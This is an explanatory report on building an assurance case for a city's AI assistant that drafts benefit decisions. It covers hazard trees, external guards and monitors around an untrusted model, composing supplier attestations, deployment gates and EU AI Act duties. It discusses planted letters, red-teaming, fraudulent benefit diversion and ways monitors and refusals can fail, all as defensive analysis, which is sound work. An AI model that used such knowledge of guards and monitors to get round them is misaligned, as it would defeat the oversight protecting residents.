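A supplier can provide an argument as well as a number. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes modular assurance cases that let a manufacturer build its own case on those of its suppliers. Each module comes with a package of linked models, including the component's hazard analysis, its architecture and how its errors spread. The city could learn from such a package what the classifier does with a text it can't read, which it couldn't learn from the 5% alone.

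### The city's argument as a tree

Suppose the assistant passes the tests from the previous section. The city's argument could then look like this:

- **Top claim:** In the tested configuration, the assistant is acceptably safe for helping this city's caseworkers decide eligibility.
  - **H1: Benefits go only to accounts that residents have confirmed.**
    - Attested claim: The payment tool pays the stated amount once, to the account on file.
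    - Assumption discharged: The account on file is the resident's own. The tool won't pay into a changed account until a caseworker has phoned the resident.
    - City's tests: 200 tasks without a forbidden action; no breach of the phone-call rule.
    - Remaining doubt: The phone number on file may have come from a fraudster's earlier letter.
  - **H2: Personal data reaches only people with a right to it.**
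    - Attested claim: None. The city built the e-mail tool and the scaffold.
    - Assumption discharged: A session can't send one household's data to another, because the scaffold ties each session to one case.
    - City's tests: A planted letter in a copy of the corpus; two weeks of red-teaming.
    - Remaining doubt: Some addresses are out of date, and e-mails involving several cases depend on a caseworker's approval.
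  - **H3: The city pays only benefits that are due.**
    - Attested claim: The payment tool's, as for H1.
    - Assumption discharged: Somebody has checked that the payment is due. The tool requires a caseworker's recorded approval of the household and amount.
    - City's tests: Approvals for the wrong household; repeated requests after a lost confirmation.
    - Remaining doubt: A caseworker may approve a payment because of a wrong draft.
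  - **H4: Wrong decisions are not noticeably more common than without the assistant.**
    - Attested claim: At least 98% of statements in the corpus match the published rules.
    - Assumptions discharged: Staff recheck the corpus after every rule change and never upload residents' letters.
    - City's tests: At least 95% of harmless tasks done correctly; the comparison of 300 decisions.
    - Remaining doubt: Errors may be concentrated in one group of residents.
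  - **These four hazards cover what can go seriously wrong.**
    - Attested claim: None.
    - City's work: The hazard analysis, repeated by a second team.
    - Remaining doubt: Both teams worked from the same diagram.

The last branch is easy to forget. Without it, a reader could accept every claim about H1 to H4 and still reject the top claim, because a fifth hazard might exist.

The base model's 4% and the classifier's 5% don't appear in the tree. Five of the city's six open assumptions were about those rates, so the argument no longer depends on them. The sixth was that somebody checks whether a payment is due, and the tool now enforces that check. But the city now relies more on its own scaffold and staff, and most of the remaining doubts are about people.

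### Trusting the model or guarding it

The city could have used the model's refusals and the classifier as the main support for the H1 branch. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this kind of reasoning "safe AI" and prefer the "safe use of AI". Engineers can assure ordinary software because they know how it works. Since nobody knows how a large model works, Bloomfield and Rushby would treat it as an untrusted black box and have something outside it check its behaviour while it runs.

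The two strategies have different drawbacks. Suppose fraudsters send the assistant 100 requests a year to divert benefits. If the city relied on the model and the classifier, and resolved every open assumption, the 4% ceiling would still allow four successes a year. Lowering the ceiling to 0.2% would take a joint test of about 1,500 requests without a failure. The city would have to repeat that test whenever the model, adapter or system prompt changed, and the result wouldn't apply to fraudsters who adapt to the safeguards. But honest residents would hardly notice these safeguards, and the suppliers would have done part of the testing.

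If the city relies on the phone-call rule instead, the result doesn't depend on which model it uses. But if residents change their bank details 300 times a month and each call takes ten minutes, staff will spend 50 hours a month on calls. Guards can also be crude. The 1,500-euro limit stops a fraudster from taking 6,000 euros in one payment, but also blocks a legitimate back payment of 2,400. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss false alarms and crude interventions in their longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024).

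A guard may also need AI. A self-driving car's guard can't recognise a pedestrian without a trained perception system, and the city can't use a fixed rule to recognise misleading advice. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI-based checkers to be different in design from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. Demonstrating that reliability takes the same kind of testing that the guard was meant to avoid. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that nobody can validate a claim that the checker and the system fail independently.

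Some AI output is easier to check than to produce. The city's model has to read a letter to find a household's income, but an ordinary program can then calculate the benefit from that income and the household size. If the result differs from the amount in the draft, the scaffold can hold the draft. This check catches errors in arithmetic and in applying the rates, but not a misread income. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest probing for bias by running several copies of a system on slightly different inputs. The city could change only the applicant's name and compare the drafts.

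Their position paper is two pages long and reports no experiments, so it can't settle their broader claim that aligning opaque models is intractable. The city's choice doesn't depend on that claim. Guards work best where the city can specify the forbidden action, as in H1 to H3. For H4, the city has to measure how the assistant behaves.

A model's attested behaviour matters even when the model is guarded, because every bad proposal that a guard stops takes up somebody's time. If the model proposed a wrongful payment in response to 15% of harmful requests instead of 4%, caseworkers would have almost four times as many wrongful proposals to reject, and more chances to approve one by mistake.

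### Calculating claims from other claims

The tree refers to dozens of records, and any update to a component can make some of them obsolete. Zhao's Composable Assurance Framework automates part of updating them. It uses the six-part record described in the first section. Whenever developers change or combine components, a program works out the new records by applying one of three kinds of rule.

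Propagation rules apply when a component changes into something else. Suppose a record says that a dataset contains no personal data, and a developer trains a model on it. Because a new component can need a new test, Zhao's framework requires a score from 0 to 1 for how well the model resists revealing what it memorised, rather than copying the dataset's yes-or-no claim to the model. The developer measures this score by attacking the model.

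Aggregation rules combine records about parallel components, such as two models that vote on an answer. Dependency rules make one claim rely on others. In Zhao's retrieval chatbot, for example, a performance score for the search model counts only if a separate record shows that training finished properly, meaning that the validation loss (the model's error on held-out data) was below 0.05 for the last ten passes through the training data.

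Together the records form a graph. When a component changes, the program rechecks only the claims that depend on it, so rechecking takes little work even in a large project. But the program can follow only the dependencies that somebody has entered. Merely showing a model its tools can weaken refusal, so the city's old refusal rate could be wrong after it adds a tool. If the graph had no link from the tool to the model's refusals, the program would keep the old rate. The city's recheck triggers would have to supply such links.

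### Merging two corpora

In the case study, the chatbot's knowledge base has 8,000 documents with an attested factual accuracy of 0.95. The developers add 2,000 documents from a less reliable source, with an accuracy of 0.80. The program averages the two values, weighted by the number of documents:

(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92

This is the correct average for a document picked at random from the merged corpus. But the search doesn't pick at random. Developers often add documents because users are asking about a subject that the old ones don't cover, so the new documents may turn up far more often than their number suggests. If they supply 60% of the retrieved passages, and the passages are typical of their sources, accuracy is

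0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.86

Then 14% of the passages that reach the model are inaccurate, instead of 8%. If the deployment policy required an accuracy of at least 0.90, the program would wrongly approve the merged corpus. The merged corpus meets that requirement only if the new documents supply at most a third of retrieved passages.

Weighting by retrieval instead of document count is better but may still mislead, because the documents retrieved most often from a source may be less accurate than the source's average. The city could have staff check 300 passages from its search logs. If accuracy were 0.86, they would find about 42 errors, compared with the 24 expected from the merged record.

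Adding documents can also make old ones misleading. If the new batch contains this year's income limits and the old batch still contains last year's, the search may return both. A sound merging rule would have to require a check for such conflicts, because no weighted average can detect them.

### Combining two models

Zhao illustrates aggregation with a pair of voting models whose robustness scores are 0.8 and 0.6, where robustness means accuracy under attack. Zhao suggests that a conservative rule might give the pair the lower score, 0.6.

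Whether that is conservative depends on how the pair reaches an answer. If the models vote and the application treats a disagreement as a failure, both have to be right. If a reliable check can pick out the right answer whenever either model gives it, only one has to be right.

| What the pair needs | Worst case | If errors are independent | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
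| At least one model right | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The worst case when both models must be right follows from the sum bound in the section on contracts. The models are wrong on 20% and 40% of inputs, so if those inputs never overlap, at least one model is wrong on 60%. The minimum of the two scores is the best possible result for such a pair. When one right model is enough, the minimum is too conservative, because it is lower than even the worst case.

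The rule still fails with a third voter. Suppose three models are each right on 60 of 100 inputs. All three might be right on the same 40 inputs, with each model alone being right on a different 20 of the remaining 60. The majority is then right on only 40 inputs, although the minimum score is 0.6.

Zhao also mentions a weighted average for models with weighted votes. If two models vote and the system picks the answer with more weight, it always picks the answer of the model with more weight, so the pair is exactly as accurate as that model. For example, if the models' accuracies are 0.6 and 0.8 and the weaker model has 60% of the weight, the weighted average is 0.68 but the pair's true accuracy is 0.6.

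All these figures assume that the pair faces the same inputs that each model faced in its own test, so they don't hold against an attacker who targets the pair.

The framework accepts functions other than the minimum, so these faults are in the example rules rather than in the idea of computing with records. An integrator should still require every rule to come with a reason and the condition under which the rule holds. For example, taking the minimum requires that the pair is right whenever its weaker member is right.

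### When the listed conditions are not enough

In Zhao's example, the claim that the chatbot is truthful depends on two records, one for the accuracy of the data and one for the search model's recall, meaning the share of relevant material that appears in its first five results. Zhao's logical formula says that if the chatbot is truthful, both records must be verified, which makes them *necessary* for the claim. The sample program accepts the claim after checking the records, as if they were also *sufficient*.

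A chatbot can fail to be truthful even when both records are in order. For example, the search may return the correct income limit, but the model may still misstate it in the draft. An and colleagues observed models going beyond the retrieved documents. The city would need a third record, from a test that compares drafts with the passages they are based on. A person would then have to judge whether the three records are enough.

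The case study's monitoring has a related problem. After release, a service checks 1,000 answers for factual errors. The error rate rises from 2% to 5%, which exceeds both the policy's limit of 3% and a higher limit of 4%, so the program restores the previous version of the chatbot. Zhao suggests the rate probably rose because users had begun asking about subjects the knowledge base doesn't cover well. Restoring the previous version would help if an update had introduced the errors, but there is no obvious reason to expect an older version to cover these subjects better. The chatbot should instead decline such questions or pass them to a person until somebody has added the missing documents.

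### What a deployment gate can check

A *deployment gate* is a program that blocks a release unless the required records are in order. It works well for four kinds of check, each of which depends on a decision someone made beforehand.

| Check | What the program compares | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Digests in the records with the files in use; signatures with a list of trusted keys | Whose signature to trust |
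| Presence | The records on hand with those the argument needs | What the argument needs |
| Expiry | Dates and recheck triggers with today's date and configuration | How long a result stays useful |
| Thresholds | Attested values with the limits in the policy | Which limits are tolerable, and whether the test resembles actual use |

For automated checks, Zhao's six-part record needs a date and a confidence interval. It has no date field, although one record in the case study carries a timestamp, so a gate can't check expiry unless the integrator adds one. The value is a single number that doesn't show how many cases the tester ran. Zhao's sample policy requires a score above 0.95 for resisting attempts to get around the model's safety training. A model that resists 96 of 100 attempts passes, but its true score could be as low as about 0.91 at 95% confidence. Zhao proposes allowing confidence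 intervals in the value field, and the gate should compare the less favorable end of the interval with the limit.

The gate can also compare a record's context with the application's if both use the same terms. If the classifier's record lists only English and the application accepts twelve languages, the gate can block the release. It can't check a condition that nobody wrote down, such as the vendor's assumption that the classifier always receives complete letters.

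Some questions can't be usefully answered with a number, so somebody has to decide whether the hazard list is complete enough, whether the tests resemble real fraud, and whether the city can accept the remaining doubts. Zhao proposes an *expert-signed attestation* for these decisions, a signed review that the gate requires alongside the automated checks. The program can confirm that the right person signed a review of this exact configuration and that the review hasn't expired, but not that the reasoning is sound or that the reviewer read the evidence.

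It therefore matters who signs. Lee and colleagues propose separate software for three groups. Developers would use a builder to assemble the case, government bodies or accredited third parties would use a validator to check it, and oversight organisations would keep approved versions in a registry. For the city's assistant, the team that built the scaffold shouldn't be the only one to approve the argument that the scaffold is safe.

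Automation can also direct a reviewer's attention. Suppose the classifier's vendor sends a new record for the same weights, with a miss rate of 3% instead of 5%. The digest matches, the signature is valid, the date is recent and the value is within the limit. But the vendor has dropped threats against caseworkers from its definition of harm, and the classifier missed those texts most often. If the record's context includes a digest of the vendor's guide to harm, the gate can detect that the guide has changed and hold the release until a reviewer has read both versions.

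## Meeting EU AI Act duties when a general-purpose model goes into a high-risk system

The city has chosen its own hazards, limits and tests, but if it is in the European Union, its argument also has to satisfy the AI Act of 2024. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A *general-purpose AI model* can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many applications. The city's base model is a general-purpose model, and the assistant built on it is a high-risk system, so both sets of rules matter to the city.

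Under the Act, a *provider* is an organisation that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a system. The city is both provider and deployer of the assistant.

### Why the assistant is high-risk and the city is its provider

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The assistant drafts eligibility decisions and approves payments, so it fits the description.

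The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. The assistant analyses individual residents' finances, which probably counts as profiling. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as reported in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement doesn't change a system's classification, and several AI systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. So the city can't avoid the high-risk rules by having caseworkers approve payments or by splitting the assistant into two models.

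An organisation can also become a provider without building anything. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, from the Commission's online edition of the amended law, sets out three ways, illustrated here with a neighbouring town:

- The town puts its own name on the city's assistant.
- It substantially modifies the assistant, for example by adding a tool that suspends benefits.
- It starts using an ordinary office chatbot to decide who is eligible.

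In the third case, the chatbot's original provider has to help the town. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so the town should read the chatbot's terms of use first.

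A separate question is whether attaching an adapter makes somebody the provider of a new general-purpose *model*. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Computing power grows roughly in proportion to the amount of training text, so if the developer trained the base model on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), an adapter would cross the threshold at about 5 trillion. An adapter trained on 50 million tokens uses one hundred-thousandth of that amount of text.

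The threshold measures the effort put into a change, not its effect on safety. Even a small adapter that falls below the threshold can weaken a model's refusals, and nobody then takes on a model provider's duties for the change. The city, as the provider of the whole system, has to detect the weakened refusals.

### What the base model's developer must hand over

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 53*, a model's provider has to give documentation to organisations that *intend* to build the model into a system, so the city can ask for it before choosing a model. The documentation must give a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help the city meet its own duties. It must also contain at least the items in Annex XII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* reproduces. These include:

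- the tasks the model is for and the types of system it can go into
- its acceptable use policy, licence, release date and methods of distribution
- how it interacts with other hardware and software, and what an integrator needs to connect it
- its architecture, number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of its training, testing and validation data, and how the developer curated them

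Annex XII doesn't list test results, although the developer has to document its evaluation results for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, which can request them. A developer could therefore provide every listed item without disclosing that its model complies with 4% of harmful requests. The city could reply that nobody can have a good understanding of the model's limitations without that number. Annex XII is only a minimum, which supports the city's argument, but the Act doesn't specify which results a developer must share.

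The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes the documentation easier to use. Its Model Documentation Form puts the information for authorities and for integrators in one document and marks who should receive each item. Developers who sign the transparency chapter also commit to answering integrators' requests for further information needed to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. This commitment helps the city more than the form does, because the city can ask for the test that produced the 4% figure. When the Code came out, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so an integrator has to check whether its model's developer made the commitment.

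Developers of open-source models don't owe integrators this documentation. To qualify for this exception, a developer must use a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the weights and information on the architecture and use. A licence limited to research doesn't qualify under the 2025 guidelines. The exception also doesn't cover models with *systemic risk*, the category for the most capable models. A city that downloads a smaller open model may therefore get only what the developer chose to publish, plus the summary of training content that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish.

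### What the city must show for the whole system

The main requirements for a high-risk system are in Articles 9 to 15, and Article 17 adds requirements for the provider's organisation.

| Article | What the provider must show | What this means for the city |
|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | It has dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the remaining risk is acceptable | Hazards H1 to H4, with limits set before testing |
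| 10: Data | Training, validation and test data are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | The adapter's data and the test letters have to reflect the city's residents |
| 11: Documentation | The technical documentation demonstrates compliance | A file with everything in Annex IV |
| 12: Records | The system logs events automatically | The scaffold records tool calls and approvals |
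| 13: Transparency | Users can interpret the output and know its limits | Caseworkers learn that a draft can misstate a rule |
| 14: Human oversight | People can override or stop the system, and know they may trust it too readily | Caseworkers have time to read what they approve |
| 15: Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Performance is appropriate, including under attack | Whole-task tests, planted letters and red-teaming |
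| 17: Quality management | Written procedures cover design, testing, suppliers, changes and incidents | Named staff are responsible for each procedure |

It is unclear how far Article 10 applies to the base model. The city can check the adapter's data and its own test letters, but it can't inspect the trillions of tokens that someone else collected for the base model. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) includes data governance among the requirements that an integrator may need its suppliers' help to meet.

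### The technical documentation, item by item

The AI Act Service Desk's *Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation must contain. The next table shows where the city would get each item. "Annex XII" marks information that the base model's developer must give the city, assuming the city has licensed a model that isn't open-source.

| Annex IV item | From suppliers | From the city | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
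| 1(a) Purpose, provider, version | Nothing | Intended use, configuration label | None |
| 1(b) Links to other systems | How the model connects (Annex XII) | The four tools and what they reach | None |
| 1(c) Software versions | The model's software (Annex XII) | Scaffold version | Libraries inside the classifier |
| 1(d) Form of supply | Nothing | Internal service for caseworkers | None |
| 1(e) Hardware | What the model needs (Annex XII) | The city's servers | None |
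| 1(f) Product photographs | Not applicable | Not applicable | None |
| 1(g)–(h) Interface and instructions | Acceptable use policy (Annex XII) | Screens and staff instructions | None |
| 2(a) Development, including third-party parts | Model description (Annex XII), adapter's training record | How the city assembled them | None |
| 2(b) Design choices and assumptions | Conditions of each attestation | Contracts, reasons for each safeguard | Assumptions that nobody has stated |
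| 2(c) Architecture and computing resources | Architecture and size (Annex XII) | Diagram of the assistant | Computing power used to train the model |
| 2(d) Training data | Type, origin and curation (Annex XII), adapter's data | Sources of the corpus | How people labelled the model's data |
| 2(e) Human oversight | Nothing | Approvals and phone calls | How often caseworkers miss a wrong draft |
| 2(f) Planned changes | Update plans, if agreed | Recheck triggers | Behaviour of future versions |
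| 2(g) Tests, logs and signed reports | Attested rates | All the city's test reports | Test data and logs behind the attested rates |
| 2(h) Cybersecurity | Signatures and digests | Limits in the scaffold and tools | None for the attacks tested |
| 3 Capabilities, limits and accuracy by group | The model's general limits (Article 53) | Hazard list, comparison of decisions | Accuracy for small groups of residents |
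| 4 Why the metrics are appropriate | Nothing | Reasons for counting actions as well as text | None |
| 5 Risk management | Known failures, if agreed | Hazard analysis and argument | Failures that other customers have seen |
| 6 Changes over time | Version notices, if agreed | Change log | None |
| 7 Standards applied | Nothing | List of standards, or the city's own solutions | Too few published standards |
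| 8 Declaration of conformity | Nothing | Signed by the city | None once the file is complete |
| 9 Monitoring after release | Incident notices, if agreed | Monitors and responses | No official template yet |

The gap in 2(c) arises because Annex IV requires the system's documentation to state the computing resources used to develop and train the system, but Annex XII doesn't require the model's developer to give the city the figure for its model. The developer records that figure in documentation for the authorities.

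A component attestation can supply part of 2(g), which calls for dated and signed test reports. But a signed record of the classifier's 5% miss rate isn't enough without the test procedure and a description of the data. The city no longer relies on that rate in its argument, so it could describe the classifier as an extra safeguard without claiming any particular performance for it.

No supplier can fill the gap in item 3. Suppose 30 of the 300 assisted decisions that senior staff checked concern self-employed residents, and staff found no errors in these. That would only support an upper limit of about 10% on the group's error rate, so the city would have to select extra cases from small groups.

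A smaller firm in the city's position could use a simplified form for the same items, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 11*.

### Putting the missing information into contracts

Article 25(4) offers a way to fill some of these gaps. The provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of a model, tool, service or other component have to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The city could agree on the following:

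- The base model's developer states the training compute, the test procedure and the results by language.
- The developer lets an independent evaluator use the harmful requests that the model complied with.
- The classifier's vendor supplies its guide to harm and tells the city when it changes.
- Every supplier reports serious failures at other customers within a fixed number of days.

The 2026 amendments introduced fines for breaching this duty of up to 15 million euros or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) applies these fines to "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator doesn't mention suppliers of ordinary components, so it is doubtful whether an authority could fine the payment tool's vendor.

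Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The developer of a small open model is therefore still covered by the requirement, even though it doesn't have to give the city Annex XII documentation. It is unclear how a written agreement would work for weights that anyone can download anonymously.

Other arrangements leave the integrator with no one to sign a written agreement. Schnurr points out that a customer who uses a model through a cloud service may have a contract only with the cloud company. The operator of a web service that an agent calls while running may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system. If the city let its assistant consult an online company register, for example, it might never get a written agreement from the register's operator. The city could instead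 download a copy of the register every night and check it like any other part of the corpus.

### No presumption from a compliant model

The city has to show that its assistant meets Articles 9 to 15 even if the base model's developer has met all its own duties under the Act, because the developer's compliance creates no presumption that the assistant conforms.

Under a *presumption of conformity*, authorities treat a requirement as met unless there is evidence to the contrary. Providers mainly get one by following a *harmonised standard*, a European standard written at the Commission's request, once the Official Journal has published a reference to it. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so a standard for general-purpose models would give the developer a presumption about the developer's duties, not the city's. The Code of Practice gives no presumption,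 although developers can use it to demonstrate their own compliance.

The AI Act has no rule that counts a general-purpose model's compliance towards that of a high-risk system built on it, though it sometimes lets compliance with one set of rules count towards another. For example, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is treated as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

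If the developer breaks its own duties, the assistant doesn't automatically fail to conform, but the city may be unable to complete its documentation. The city can then complain to the AI Office, a right Article 89 gives integrators.

### Whether integrators get enough information

Some of the arguments for keeping the current duties are practical. A developer can't test for misdirected benefits in a city it knows nothing about, and a longer mandatory list would apply to every integrator, including those building harmless applications. Schnurr notes that the vague wording of Article 25(4) lets companies find solutions that suit their case. He also warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk customers if they find the duty to share information excessive or uncertain, or fear revealing trade secrets.

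Schnurr argues that uncertainty under the present rules about what suppliers must share could itself discourage investment, and he wants guidance based on principles and worked examples. He also observes that when several models interact, the risks may differ from those of each model alone, so somebody has to analyse the whole system. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in how much the law requires of suppliers, though he alone is responsible for its views.

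How much the missing information matters depends on the integrator's safety argument. The city relies on a payment tool that requires approvals and a scaffold that ties each session to one case. For these safeguards, it needs to know how to connect the model but little about how often the model refuses, so the information listed in Annex XII is nearly enough. An integrator that relied on refusals would need the test texts, the definition of harm and the failures, which Annex XII does not list.

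### Who checks the result

Article 43 sets out how a provider proves that its system conforms. Some high-risk systems must be assessed with the involvement of a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a government. Within Annex III, this can currently apply only to biometric systems, such as facial recognition. For benefits systems, the procedure is *internal control*, so the city assesses its own compliance.

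It must verify that its quality management system meets Article 17, that its technical documentation shows compliance, and that it developed and monitors the assistant as the documentation describes. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the assistant in an EU database. As a public deployer, it must also assess the assistant's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

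Unlike in the smart card industry, no outsider has to read the argument before the assistant goes into use. A national authority can demand the documentation later, but by then a flaw may already have cost residents money. The city could still hire an independent reviewer, who might find the missing fifth hazard, although the review would create no legal presumption.

Substantial modifications require a new assessment. Changes that the city planned for and covered in the first assessment generally don't count as substantial, which is a good reason to include the recheck triggers in the documentation from the start. The city can easily plan for replacing a few outdated benefit rules, but it's hard to plan for the behaviour of a base model that doesn't exist yet.

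### The position in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities weren't ready. Older copies of the Act show the wrong dates for these duties. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes.

| Rule or document | Position |
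|---|---|
| Duties of model providers | Apply since 2 August 2025; models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including benefits | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Harmonised standards | Still in development in November 2026 |
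| Guidelines on suppliers' and integrators' responsibilities | On the Commission's list of planned guidelines |
| Template for the monitoring plan | Due by 2 September 2027 |

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises the models, but a national authority will supervise the city's assistant, because the AI Office supervises a system only in special cases, such as when the same company provides both the model and the system.

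The standards are late. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) says that by May 2026 the European standards bodies had released drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management for public comment, but most other standards were still in preparation. On 27 November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these bodies work. Where no published standard applies, Annex IV requires the city to describe its own solutions in detail.

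*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which describes the Commission's plans, also lists guidelines on substantial modification. Until both sets are published, the city has to interpret Article 25 for itself.

Article 25(4) is among the postponed duties, so for benefits systems the Act doesn't yet require suppliers to sign a written agreement. For now, the city's best leverage is its choice of supplier. It should agree on the terms before it buys, because a vendor that has already been paid has less reason to let the city see its test records.

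If the city puts the assistant into use before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design after that date, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply. A significant change ends this grace period immediately. Suppose the city launches in March 2027 and replaces the base model in 2028. The Act doesn't specify whether this replacement counts as a significant change, but the new model could alter refusals, drafts and tool use all at once, so the city should have its full documentation ready before the switch.
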